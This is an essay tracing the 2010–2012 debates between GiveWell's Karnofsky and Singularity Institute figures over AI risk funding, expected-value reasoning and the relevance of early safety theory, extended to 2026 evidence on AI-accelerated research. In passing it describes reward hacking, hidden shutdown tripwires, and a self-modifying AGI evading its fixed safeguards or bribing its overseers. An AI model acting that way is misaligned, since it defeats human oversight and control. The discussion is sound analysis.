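Karnofsky first gave his opinion in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a short blog post from June. He had read Less Wrong and talked to Vassar, and he thought AI carried enormous risks and benefits. He regretted that many people laughed the subject off, but he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors. He planned to attend its conference and said he might change his mind in either direction. When a reader commented that GiveWell's standard methods could not handle this problem, he agreed and said GiveWell hoped to broaden them.

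In the February 2011 interview, Karnofsky told the institute that he accepted many of its most controversial views. He agreed that an unfriendly AI was an existential risk and that a Friendly one, if someone could build it first, would do astronomical good, but he doubted that the institute's work would help bring this about. Most of the people who seemed better qualified to judge either ignored the institute or shared his doubts. Since the staff had no immediate plans for more money, he asked whether GiveWell should tell existing donors that the institute was a "hold", which they should keep supporting, or a "sell", which they should drop. He left the interview without an answer and proposed to talk to Tallinn next.

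The institute's supporters later complained about these notes. Murray ran the visiting fellows programme. Louie Helm, who became the institute's director of development that September, said Murray was the wrong person to ask about funding, and compared it to asking a random boy scout about the finances of the Boy Scouts of America. Muehlhauser also said that Murray's answers had represented the institute poorly. Karnofsky replied that Vassar had arranged the meeting, and that Vassar and Willey, both senior people at the institute, had sent corrections before he published anything.

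The institute's answer about money drew criticism. In the Less Wrong thread *GiveWell.org interviews SIAI*, one reader was disappointed that the institute had no definite plan for a larger budget. Another replied that the institute's work depended on finding the right people, so it could not expand the way a health programme can. A third found this plausible but wanted the institute to show that there were good people it could not afford to hire. In January 2012, in a comment under his original post, Karnofsky wrote that the institute's representatives now implied they could use more money but had shown no interest in explaining this to him in detail. Muehlhauser answered such complaints by saying that the institute had since published a strategic plan and a list of projects for donors to support.

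### The exchange with Jaan Tallinn

Karnofsky and Tallinn spoke by phone on 10 May 2011 and then exchanged emails until 24 June. Dario Amodei, who had been helping GiveWell with its mathematics and is now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, joined the call. Tallinn says in the transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011) that he knew only a limited amount about the institute's research and valued the institute mainly for having pointed out the problem. He put the chance that people would die in an AGI disaster in double digits, and compared himself to someone with a terminal disease who is looking for a cure. He thought waiting for a better time to start would be much worse than starting too early.

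Tallinn also compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei thought this assumed too much. There might be no bomb, or it might look nothing like what they expected, and their attempts to defuse it might set it off. Karnofsky was willing to suppose there was a bomb, but said that people who know nothing about bombs may have no useful advice for the bomb squad, in which case they should work on something else. Tallinn replied that human intelligence had already transformed the planet, so anyone who claimed the institute's work could not be useful had the burden of proof.

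Most of the emails concern what Karnofsky later called tool AI, a system modelled on Google Maps that would report the best plan without carrying it out. Near the end, Tallinn restated Karnofsky's position as at least 99 per cent confidence that the first AGI would be of this kind, and that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to build a more dangerous kind. Tallinn put the probability of all three at less than 10 per cent because there were "too many ANDs", and probably less than 1 per cent once he considered other evidence. Karnofsky said the restatement was not exactly his view but might be close enough.

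A year later, Karnofsky made the same complaint about the institute, saying that its scenario depended on too many specific assumptions. Both complaints can be correct, because any detailed prediction of the future is improbable, and showing that one is improbable does little to show that another is likely. The two men's real disagreement was about when to fund the research despite this uncertainty. Tallinn would fund it unless it was almost certain to be useless. Karnofsky wanted a positive reason to think it would be useful, which is the more natural standard for a charity evaluator, since other charities could use the same money.

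In an explanation reproduced in the Less Wrong post *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, Karnofsky said that he and Tallinn disagreed more about philosophy, such as how to act on low probabilities, and about how people would use AI than about computer science. Tallinn saw less need for this explanation because he thought one concrete disagreement, about the likelihood of the Google Maps scenario, was enough to explain why they valued the institute so differently.

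### The verdict of May 2012

By 2012 GiveWell had started GiveWell Labs, a programme open to any giving opportunity in any field, so the institute was no longer outside its scope. In his May 2012 post, Karnofsky wrote that "we still do not currently plan to recommend SI". This decision was the only part of the post that GiveWell endorsed as an organisation. The rest of the staff agreed with the decision but had not necessarily examined each of his arguments, and he asked readers to attribute those to him alone.

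His personal judgement was much harsher than a refusal to recommend the institute. He thought its case for its work was "both wrong and poorly argued". He had three main objections: that even an AGI designed to be Friendly would be extremely dangerous, that the institute had ignored tool AI, and that its scenario was too specific. He also listed complaints about how the institute was run. He expected its research to have no effect, but thought any effect it did have would make a catastrophe more likely.

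Some objections to the institute's case were that AGI might be a long way off, might be less powerful than the institute expected, or might bargain with people rather than attack them. Karnofsky wrote that if these had been the only objections, he would have found the case strong enough to justify investment. He thought existential risk in general was a fairly promising cause and had put it on the agenda of GiveWell Labs.

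He also advised donors to withhold money, which he thought, given the state of the institute's finances, was "likely better for its mission than donating to it". He did not want to push this to the extreme, because he saw a better case for the institute having some funding than for its having as much as it did. His reasons for withholding money were that losing donations would give the institute an incentive to improve and that its approach to Friendly AI might increase the danger. The second reason would not persuade a donor who rejects his argument about tool AI, but the first could still persuade one who considers the research vital and thinks the institute is doing it badly.

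Muehlhauser replied in July that reforms cost money and do not excite donors. He argued that the institute was improving quickly and that withholding money would stop that. This partly conflicts with his earlier comments under Karnofsky's post, where he wrote that many of the recent reforms were cheap and that a lack of money was not what had delayed them, although he thought the institute did need more money by then. His account makes it doubtful that funding alone would have fixed the institute, but it doesn't show that cutting funding would have done so.

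Karnofsky suggested a donor-advised fund for donors determined to work on existential risk. This is an account at a public charity into which a donor pays money now, recommending later which organisations should receive it. One person could open a fund with "existential risk" in its name, and others could add to it until a better organisation appeared. Muehlhauser asked which charity would run it, and pointed out that American charities often follow a donor's recommendations but don't have to. He also thought the institute would be easier to reform than to replace, because it already had donors, public attention and experienced people. His second objection is more serious, since a fund that waits for a better organisation is only useful if one eventually appears.

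Karnofsky explained what might change his mind. He could not promise to read every comment, but he would carefully consider a reply of up to 50,000 words if the institute's executive director or a majority of its board authorised it. The limit gave the institute a reason to choose its best material. The institute marked 13,940 words for him to consider. New achievements or endorsements might also persuade him. If he came to see the institute as an outstanding opportunity, he expected to try to raise money for it.

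### Small chances of huge benefits

Supporters of the institute often told Karnofsky that his criticisms did not matter much. Even if its arguments were weak and its staff unimpressive, they said, the stakes were so high that a tiny chance of success would make it a good investment. This is an argument from expected value, in which a one-in-a-million chance of saving seven billion people counts the same as saving 7,000 people for certain.

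Karnofsky considered this a form of Pascal's mugging, a problem Yudkowsky had named. In it, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm an enormous number of people if you refuse. You don't believe the threat, but you can't be completely certain it's false. The stranger can name enough victims to make paying look like the better choice, however small a probability you give the threat.

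In the comments on Karnofsky's 2010 post, the philosopher Nick Beckstead defended acting on small chances with the example of voting. A single vote in an American swing state has roughly a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet nobody considers voting a case of Pascal's mugging. Karnofsky replied that he objected to figures nobody had serious evidence for, not to low probabilities as such. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion early deaths if he had confidence in the figures. Beckstead answered that people can often say a probability is above some minimum even when they can't say what the probability is. Karnofsky replied that he could not comfortably put the institute's chance of success above any minimum.

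He made the argument more formal in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). It begins with two restaurants, one with three reviews averaging 5 stars and the other with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second more. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate accounted for the number of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each with the site's average score of 3.66. Under that rule, three 5-star reviews produce a score of about 3.97, and 200 reviews averaging 4.75 produce about 4.70.

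For charities, Karnofsky used two bell curves. One is the prior, which describes how much good actions usually do, before anyone considers the estimate in question. He gave it a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The other describes the likely error in the estimate. Amodei worked out how to combine them. The best guess is an average of the two means, each weighted by 1 divided by its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation. If the estimate is X and its error has a standard deviation of s, the best guess is:

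(0 × 1 + X × 1/s²) ÷ (1 + 1/s²) = X ÷ (1 + s²)

| Estimate (X) | Standard deviation of its error (s) | Best guess after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | about 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 0.001 |

In the last two rows, the error is as large as the estimate, so the true value could easily be zero or twice the estimate. The formula then becomes X ÷ (X² + 1), which is slightly less than 1 ÷ X. Once X is greater than 1, a larger estimate based on equally poor evidence is worth less than a smaller one.

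Supporters of explicit calculation thought they were already being cautious. They might assume a 99.99 per cent chance that an estimate was completely wrong and multiply it by 0.0001. This reduces an estimate of 1,000 to 0.1, which is a hundred times the adjusted figure in the table, and an estimate of a million to 100, while Karnofsky's formula gives about one millionth. A mugger can overcome any fixed discount by raising the number.

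Karnofsky used this formula to defend preferring estimates with good evidence behind them, ideally from several independent sources. He did not want donors to run it on real charities, since nobody can say exactly what the prior should be. His scepticism also came from experience. According to GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, its staff had looked closely at one of the most prominent sources of cost-effectiveness figures for aid and found major problems in it.

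### How much depends on the prior

The philosopher Toby Ord, of Giving What We Can, which recommends charities, objected in the comments on GiveWell's 2011 post. He agreed that people should adjust rough estimates toward what they already have reason to expect. But he thought a bell curve was the wrong prior for cases like the mugger's, even with value on a logarithmic scale.

A 2013 Less Wrong post, *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, develops this objection. A bell curve has very thin tails, so extreme values are almost impossible. On Karnofsky's prior, a true value of 10 is about 10²² times less likely than a value of 0. The model therefore rules out enormous benefits mostly through its prior, before any evidence is considered. The post also uses a test from Shulman, who pointed out that vaccination in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more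 cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. Under a bell curve, a charity has one chance in hundreds of billions of being more than seven standard deviations above the mean, so differences of that size are very hard to explain.

The 2013 post then uses a prior with a fatter tail. It assumes that every charity saves at least ten lives per million dollars and that the chance of saving at least X is (10/X) to the power of 1.5. One charity in 1,000 then saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars, a level the post associates with good international aid, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. The second kind is 1,000 times rarer but does 100 times as much good, so a donor would need evidence only about ten times stronger to make up the difference, which is demanding but not impossible.

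The post quotes Karnofsky as saying that what matters is whether the chance of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. In this example it does, so he is right that larger claims need better evidence. If he means that the adjustment settles the question, he is wrong, because under some other priors the chance falls more slowly than X rises. One such prior favours whatever a short computer program can produce, which includes unimaginably large numbers. Anyone who adopts such a prior avoids Karnofsky's adjustment but has no obvious defence against the mugger.

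The post also uses some real figures, which support Karnofsky more than its title suggests. An asteroid large enough to cause human extinction hits Earth about once in 100 million years, a one-in-a-million risk per century, or roughly 10,000 expected deaths among people now alive. Astronomers ruled out an imminent impact of this size for about $100 million. That comes to $10,000 per life, ten times the post's figure for international aid. Salamon had estimated that AI risk research saves eight existing lives per dollar. Counting only people alive today, aid would be the better choice only if her estimate had less than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being correct.

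The asteroid figure has a fairly solid basis, and it makes existential risk work look worse than aid unless the donor also counts future generations. Salamon's figure makes it look thousands of times better, but depends on a series of guesses about a technology nobody had built. This is the pattern Karnofsky warns against with his adjustment. According to the 2013 post, someone might cut Salamon's estimate by a few orders of magnitude, but this would probably not change the conclusion.

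Karnofsky replied that he agreed with the post's title and always had. He thought the adjustment defeats only a charity that has no strong argument for its own effectiveness and relies on the size of the stakes. He also thought people underestimated the long-term effects of ordinary good works. Someone whose life a charity saves may go on to help others, so aid might also slightly improve humanity's prospects. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* argues that one such effect, earlier settlement of space through faster economic growth, is trivial compared with even a very small reduction in the risk of extinction. Growth might also make the world safer or more dangerous. The post does not estimate that effect, and argues only that it would be a surprising coincidence if bed nets were the best way to prevent extinction.

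The institute's leaders did not defend the tiny-chance argument either. In the February 2011 interview, they told Karnofsky that "others may invoke Pascal's Mugging on our behalf but we don't." Yudkowsky rejected the argument because he thought some ways to reduce existential risk had at least a medium chance of working, and that donors should prefer those. He also thought it was bad reasoning to say that a probability could be as small as you like, because someone who argues that way no longer has to care what the world is like. The blog Slate Star Codex later wrote that the AI risk movement did not depend on the argument or use it very often.

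Muehlhauser held that the chance of a large impact was not tiny. The adjustment is therefore a good answer to some of the institute's supporters but does not refute the institute. But it makes Goertzel's complaint more important, because an institute that says its chances are substantial needs a published argument for that claim, and Muehlhauser himself said it had not yet written many of its arguments down clearly.

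### Which charities to compare it with

In his July reply, Muehlhauser argued that AI was the most important existential risk because a Friendly AI could prevent every other catastrophe, whereas success against a threat such as engineered diseases would only buy time until the next dangerous technology. He also thought AI was probably the first existential risk people would have to face. He then compared the institute with what he considered its closest counterpart, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The Oxford institute had prestige and published more papers, but the Singularity Institute was free to do stranger things, such as running Less Wrong and looking for mathematicians among the readers of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction.

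Karnofsky thought this comparison was too narrow and wanted to judge the institute against every organisation that asks for donations. He was also unconvinced that AI was the most important existential risk, because Muehlhauser had explained how much good a solution would do but not how likely a donor was to help produce one. He also rejected Bostrom's claim that the loss from an existential catastrophe is so great that preventing one should be a dominant concern for anyone who wants to help humanity as a whole.

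This last disagreement largely explains the others. If Bostrom is right, almost any competent work on existential risk beats almost any other charity, and a donor only has to find the best group in the field. If he is wrong, or only partly right, the institute has to compete with charities that distribute bed nets. In a later email conversation (Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser 2014), Karnofsky admitted that GiveWell had been "somewhat tight-lipped and ambiguous" about its views on the value of the far future. He said he had found his views hard to put into words, and denied that public relations was the reason.

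Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser had answered several of Karnofsky's criticisms by saying that the institute was gathering experts on the whole problem of Friendly AI, not just working on one design. Karnofsky conceded that this broader mission weakened those criticisms, but he thought it made the institute harder to evaluate. A group with one narrow task, such as working out how to design a safe utility function without experiments, can set deadlines and let outsiders check its results. A group that aims to reduce AI risk in general, and spends most of its time building a community, gives donors much less to check. Donors then have to rely on their opinion of the people involved, so those people need to be more impressive.

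Muehlhauser's comparison with Oxford is the right one for a donor who has already decided to spend money on AI risk, but it leaves out the option of waiting. Karnofsky did not think a donor should support an organisation just because it was the only one working on a cause, and his donor-advised fund was meant to let such donors wait. A donor who is still choosing between causes needs an argument that AI research is a better use of money than aid, which the comparison doesn't provide.

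## Would safety research done in 2012 still matter when advanced AI arrived?

The institute was developing a safety theory for machines that might be decades away. In his third main objection, Karnofsky doubted that the theory would still be useful when they arrived. He thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the institute's distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would end up seeming "essentially nonsensical, irrelevant and/or unimportant".

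### Two routes to irrelevance

Karnofsky called the institute's scenario "conjunctive", meaning that it comes true only if several things all happen. AGI has to arrive in a sudden jump, before lesser AI has transformed the world. It also has to be the kind of machine that can have a chosen goal, and nobody can have found a better theory in the meantime. He thought the jump unlikely, because computers already outdid people at a steadily growing number of tasks. He also complained that nobody seemed to have argued publicly that a jump was likely. That was a little unfair to Yudkowsky, whose 2008 chapter did argue for sharp jumps, though mostly by comparison with a nuclear reactor.

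Specialised AI might change the world so much that nothing written in 2012 still applied, or it might do the research better. In a 2011 email exchange with Tallinn, Karnofsky imagined a "philosopher AI" that could do only philosophy, but at a superhuman level, and would quickly surpass everything the institute had written. He also imagined a social science AI that showed that a theory of Friendliness would have almost no effect on the people who eventually built AGI. He argued that anyone seeking knowledge that will be useful only once society can build an AGI is "almost guaranteeing" that someone will have a far better tool for producing it by then.

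Tallinn replied that nobody could simply assume such a tool would exist, just as nobody could simply assume an asteroid would strike that afternoon. He wanted a plausible story about who would build it and use it for safety. The developers of specialised AI he had met usually knew nothing about the problem, and those who did had often heard of it through the institute. He thought there was a real chance, but well below 50 per cent, that people would use specialised AI to prevent AGI altogether, for instance by setting up a world government that controlled everything.

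Karnofsky's argument applies to any tool that speeds up safety research enough, not just the two he imagines. But it is incomplete, because someone would still have to decide what to ask the tool and whether to believe its answers, and earlier research might help with both.

Safety research done in 2012 could also prove irrelevant even if AGI arrives suddenly. In ordinary software development, Karnofsky wrote, there is often no practical difference between "intelligent" and "Friendly". As far as he knew, the programmers of Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer, could judge its intelligence only by checking whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give. Apple's assistant Siri counted as intelligent if it was helpful. If developers always work this way, they might build Friendliness into an AGI without treating it as a separate problem.

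Checking a machine's answers works as long as people can recognise a good one. Watson's makers could look up the correct answer to a quiz question, but there is no such way to check a plan for reorganising the world economy. The institute worried mainly about machines whose work could not be checked this way, and whose actions might seem good to the programmers without being good.

### The 2011 phone call

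Karnofsky had raised the same doubt with Tallinn on the phone in May 2011. Tallinn wanted the institute to build safety tools, such as "tripwires", automatic mechanisms that would stay hidden from an AGI and shut it down if it began to behave abnormally. He admitted that nobody could say exactly how valuable such tools were, because nobody knew when anyone would need them. Karnofsky made that point by comparing the institute's work to designing Facebook before anyone had the Internet, or perhaps even a computer. Tallinn accepted the comparison but said he was not trying to launch a product, and he thought the danger too great to wait.

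Amodei had objections besides timing to Tallinn's image of defusing a bomb. He found the concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI so vague that, to him, the leading possibility was that they "just won't apply at all to what actually happens". He also thought that a company such as Google or Facebook might change people's idea of what an intelligent system is within a few years. Tallinn considered this unlikely, except perhaps at Google, and said he would look to neuroscientists and AGI start-ups instead. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. Amodei had the better guess about where to look, though Tallinn had allowed for Google as a possible exception.

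Karnofsky also pointed out that the institute's research assumed one specific kind of hard takeoff, in which a computer rewrites its own source code. Tallinn agreed that there could be other kinds. For example, a group of scientists might be uploaded into computers and use their new abilities to build an AGI very quickly. He thought every kind was dangerous because people could not steer or reverse it once it began. This is a good reason to study takeoffs in general, but a weaker reason to study self-rewriting programs, which the institute's theorists were mostly doing.

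### Whether the case needs a hard takeoff

Goertzel expected the path to an AGI capable of a hard takeoff to be "somewhat gradual, not extremely sudden". On that view, people would live with weaker systems for some time and learn from them, so a theory written before any of those systems existed would have little to add. He also had his own version of the irrelevance argument. He thought it highly likely that once people had linked their brains to an advanced AGI, most of their old ideas, including Friendly AI and the laws of physics, would seem "extremely limited and ridiculous". This argument is too broad to be useful, because it applies equally to Goertzel's own plans for a good outcome, and because people have to get through the arrival of AGI before they can look back on their old ideas that way.

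In July 2012 Muehlhauser replied that the institute's case did not need a hard takeoff at all. He admitted that the misunderstanding was natural, given the institute's name, Yudkowsky's long defence of hard takeoff and a research summary that described the risk in terms of self-improvement. The argument he gave instead came from an unpublished outline that he had written with Shulman, Beckstead and Paul Christiano. It has four steps:

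1. Machines will eventually perform most tasks. They are easy to copy and modify, which would make them economically dominant even without other advantages.
2. Machines will not necessarily do things people like. They may pursue goals of their own, and it is very hard to specify a goal that produces exactly what people want.
3. People can do things now that make a good result more likely, such as working out how to limit AIs or how to get rival developers to cooperate.
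4. They should start soon. Some of the problems may take decades, companies have stronger reasons to build AI than to count its costs to society, and the change might come quickly.

One reason to expect a quick change was the surplus of cheap hardware that the institute had described in 2010, which Muehlhauser called "computing overhang". Once someone wrote the software for AGI, the world could go from one autonomous AI to 10 billion as fast as people could copy the program, even if no machine improved itself.

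The overhang is only a partial answer to Goertzel. Gradual progress in software would give people time to study weaker systems, as he hoped, but the first capable AGI might still be followed very soon by a great many others.

The four steps have a different weakness as a reply to Karnofsky. He mainly doubted the third and fourth, and Muehlhauser defended those by making the category of useful research very broad. The claim that *some* safety research done in 2012 would prove useful is hard to deny, but a donor can learn little from it about the institute's own theory. Muehlhauser answered that the team of experts the institute wanted would keep checking which research was likely to be made obsolete by later developments. That makes the team more likely to be useful, though mainly because it could drop work that had stopped mattering.

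### How the odds combine

Karnofsky and Tallinn each accused the other of relying on a long chain of assumptions. Karnofsky eventually remarked that anyone can reword a prediction to look like an endless chain of separate assumptions. An example with invented numbers shows why both men could feel sure of themselves.

Suppose research helps only if five independent things all happen, and each has an 80 per cent chance. The chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so the research probably won't help even though each step is likely. Now suppose there are three independent routes by which research might help, each with a 33 per cent chance. The chance that all three fail is 0.67³, or about 30 per cent, so at least one succeeds about 70 per cent of the time. A sceptic who describes one route in detail and a supporter who counts the routes can therefore start from the same numbers and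 reach opposite conclusions.

Both calculations assume independence, which is doubtful here. Five steps with an 80 per cent chance each could have a joint chance as high as 80 per cent, if they always succeed or fail together, or as low as zero, if one of them always fails. The three routes may also have steps in common:

| Assumption | Chance that research helps |
|---|---|
| One route with five steps at 80% each | 33% |
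| Three independent routes of this kind | 70% |
| Three routes that share one of their five steps | 64% |
| Three routes that share four of their five steps | 41% |
| Three routes that share one step, and that step has only a 10% chance | 8% |

The last row is closest to Karnofsky's position. Early theory can help only if its concepts still apply to the machines people actually build. If the chance of that is less than 10 per cent, the total chance that the theory helps is also less than 10 per cent, however many ways it could help. Muehlhauser's argument shows that AI could be dangerous in many ways, which makes the danger more likely but doesn't make a particular theory more likely to fit. He needed to dispute the 10 per cent figure directly. The record since 2012 provides some evidence about that figure.

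### What became of the early research

By 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff were working on the especially hard problem of how a self-rewriting program could trust a successor that reasons by the same rules. The difficulty comes from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which implies that a consistent mathematical system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

The companies that build today's leading models have had little use for this work. They train neural networks, the kind of system Yudkowsky had criticised as opaque, and no line of code specifies a network's goal in a form that researchers could prove things about. Karnofsky's forecast about the theory itself therefore looks right so far, though a future AI might redesign itself in a way that makes the old problems relevant again.

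But Karnofsky's figure of more than 90 per cent was about the concept of Friendly and Unfriendly goals, which has held up much better than the theory. People now usually call the same distinction "aligned" and "misaligned". *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) called for a pause or a substantial slowdown in AI development, and one of its main reasons was that companies were not on track to align the systems they would soon build. Amodei's suspicion in 2011 that the concepts would not apply at all has held up badly for the same reason.

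The people who worked on the problem early also turned out to matter. Christiano, who helped with the outline behind Muehlhauser's four steps, later led alignment research at OpenAI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano invented reinforcement learning from human feedback there. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. The method draws little on the institute's theory of self-rewriting programs, and nobody could have tested it on a language model in 2012 because no suitable model existed. This fits Karnofsky's remark about Facebook quite well. Christiano's career also gives some support to Muehlhauser's idea of gathering people instead of relying on one theory, although he might well have taken up the subject without the institute.

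The same method makes a language model useful and teaches it to behave acceptably, so to a large extent developers have built intelligence and helpfulness together, as Karnofsky suggested they would. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, one of the main disagreements in a November 2026 debate between the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil was how much it matters that current AIs mostly seem "pretty nice". Christiano expects developers to make progress for a few more generations by fixing "reward hacks", in which a system earns a high score in a way its makers did not intend, and by building better automatic graders. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. A reward hack is a small example of a system being intelligent without being helpful, because the system has to be clever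 enough to find the loophole.

Christiano describes the hope that AIs will work out how to align a superintelligence during the intelligence explosion itself. This is very close to Karnofsky's prediction that better tools would take over the research. Because it is still only a hope for the hardest part of the problem, nobody can yet say that AI has made earlier safety research obsolete. The tools also differ from the ones Karnofsky imagined. An AI that could only do philosophy would be fairly easy to trust, but these would be general systems, and people would need some way to tell whether the systems doing the safety research were safe.

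### How fast AI research is speeding up

How much time people will have to check that work depends on how quickly AI speeds up its own development. The best evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a research group that evaluates advanced AI systems. A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data on Anthropic's models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

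The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the strongest part of the case. Still, the result surprised people who followed the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

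Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the work of each researcher. Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better methods. If each had supplied half of the earlier progress and computing power kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra gives a range of two to three times for this speedup in methods.

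Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra's simple model weights them equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product. With the same computing power, doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when people make them faster, which brings Cotra to a rough figure of ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. In July, Kwa (2026), also at METR, had reached the more cautious conclusion that AI coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. Kwa inferred this, on standard economic assumptions, from Anthropic's contributors merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some colleagues disagreed with the conclusion.

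People have used steadily more capable models for years, as Goertzel expected, and the speed-up comes from researchers and AIs working together, so this is not a hard takeoff in Yudkowsky's sense of "weeks or less". Karnofsky and Tallinn both expected something like this in their 2011 emails. Tallinn predicted that teams would use early versions of an AGI as programmers, because software companies are always looking for talent. Karnofsky agreed that teams would ask a budding AGI how to improve it, but expected them to consider its suggestions themselves rather than give it open-ended authority to act.

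Progress that starts gradually may still speed up, however. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year. Lifland and colleagues, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calculated from METR's figures that AI's contribution alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of this happening by November 2026 had been less than 4 per cent. They now expect that, unless companies deliberately slow down, AI will probably reach the point in 2027 where a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

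Erdil expects advanced AI to take longer. In the debate that Patel hosted, he gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, put the chance of such an explosion by then at more than 50 per cent. The two agreed that the difference was not huge and that even a 20 per cent chance warranted a serious plan.

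In 2011 Tallinn gave at least a 10 per cent chance of AGI within two decades, and Karnofsky did not find this unreasonable. When Karnofsky called AGI "far" off, he meant that people would invent many revolutionary specialised AIs first, even if all of this took less than 20 years. Much of the help with AI research now comes from general models instead. If Lifland and colleagues are right, an AI able to redo the institute's research from scratch may arrive only months before the machines that research was about, leaving people little time to check the AI's work. On Erdil's median forecast, they would have more than a decade.

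## Can safety be proved in advance, or must it be learned by experiment?

Despite their other disagreements, Goertzel and Karnofsky both wanted people to learn from working systems, and neither believed that a theory finished before anyone switched on an AGI could make it safe. Goertzel doubted that anyone could prove the safety of a machine that was practical to run. Karnofsky supposed for the sake of argument that the institute had such a proof, and still expected disaster.

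### Why Goertzel doubted that a proof was possible

A mathematical proof shows that a conclusion follows from assumptions, so it applies to a real machine only if those assumptions are true of that machine. Goertzel complained in his 2010 post that people who demanded "provably" safe AGI rarely said what they meant by that. He guessed that they meant a proof whose assumptions some responsible party found reasonable, and asked whether that party would be the overwhelming majority of scientists or the institute.

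A safety proof would have to assume some physics, because a real computer is a physical object. Physicists' understanding of the world changes radically from time to time, and Goertzel thought the next revision might make a proof irrelevant. He added a deliberately outlandish example that no proof could rule out, in which aliens are waiting for humanity to reach an IQ of 333 before they swoop down and eat everyone. The physics objection is weaker than it looks, since new theories have usually kept the old predictions for ordinary conditions, and engineers verify chip designs without worrying about future changes in physics. The objection is stronger when the proof is about a superintelligence, which might discover and use effects that its designers knew nothing about.

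Goertzel also objected that proving a machine will always pursue goal G is useless until somebody can write "safety" as G. He thought human values were too vague and changeable for that. Yudkowsky had proposed a method called Coherent Extrapolated Volition, in which the machine works out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Goertzel called this "incredibly infeasible". He offered an alternative, Coherent Aggregated Volition, but admitted that it was neither guaranteed to succeed nor neatly formalised.

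Goertzel also strongly suspected that any system with high general intelligence and realistic computing resources would be unpredictable in some fundamental way. He said that neuroscience and his own design work both suggested this, but did not explain how. Unpredictable behaviour alone would not refute the institute's position, because the institute wanted guarantees only about an AGI's goals. Goertzel needed the stronger claim that those goals would be unpredictable too. The neural networks that companies have built since then fit that claim fairly well, but they show only what companies found practical to build. Another design with realistic computing needs might be easier to prove things about.

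### A nearly provable design

Goertzel had tried to design a provable system himself. In March 2010, seven months before the post about the Scary Idea, he published *Chinese Parent Theorem*, a blog post about an AGI that would keep its original goals while becoming too intelligent for its creators to understand. He called such a machine "steadfast", whether its goals were good or bad, and deliberately separated this problem from that of making the goals Friendly.

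Goertzel's design was GOLEM, the Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture. His *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) describes it as a shell that programmers could put around various AGI systems, including OpenCog. One program controls the machine while the rest of GOLEM searches for a better program to replace it. For each candidate, a predictor estimates which future worlds would probably follow if the candidate took over, and the GoalEvaluator scores those worlds by the original goals. The Tester checks the predictor against a stored record of past events, and a MetaProgram runs the whole cycle. A more intelligent program can therefore take control only if GOLEM predicts that it would serve the original goals better.

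GOLEM must predict the effects of programs more capable than the one it is running, across a vast number of possible worlds. Goertzel called the design "horribly computationally inefficient" and did not expect anyone to build it soon. He still thought it was closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the institute had made public, though he had only an informal argument that GOLEM might be steadfast.

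In the "fixed" version of GOLEM, the MetaProgram, the Tester and the GoalEvaluator can never change, while in the "adaptive" version everything can. The fixed version is easier to reason about, but Goertzel (2024) argued in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* that a system with some unchangeable parts will often find ways around them using the parts it can change. It might also ask people to alter the supposedly unchangeable code, bribe them or negotiate with them.

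Goertzel proposed instead to give an AGI "metagoals", goals about how it manages its other goals. Some of these rely on the Contraction Mapping Theorem. Let F be one round of self-modification, and let d(x, y) measure how different two versions of the system are. If some number c below 1 satisfies d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y) for every pair of versions, repeated rounds bring the system ever closer to a single state that F leaves unchanged. With c = 0.9, for example, the distance to that state falls below a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds.

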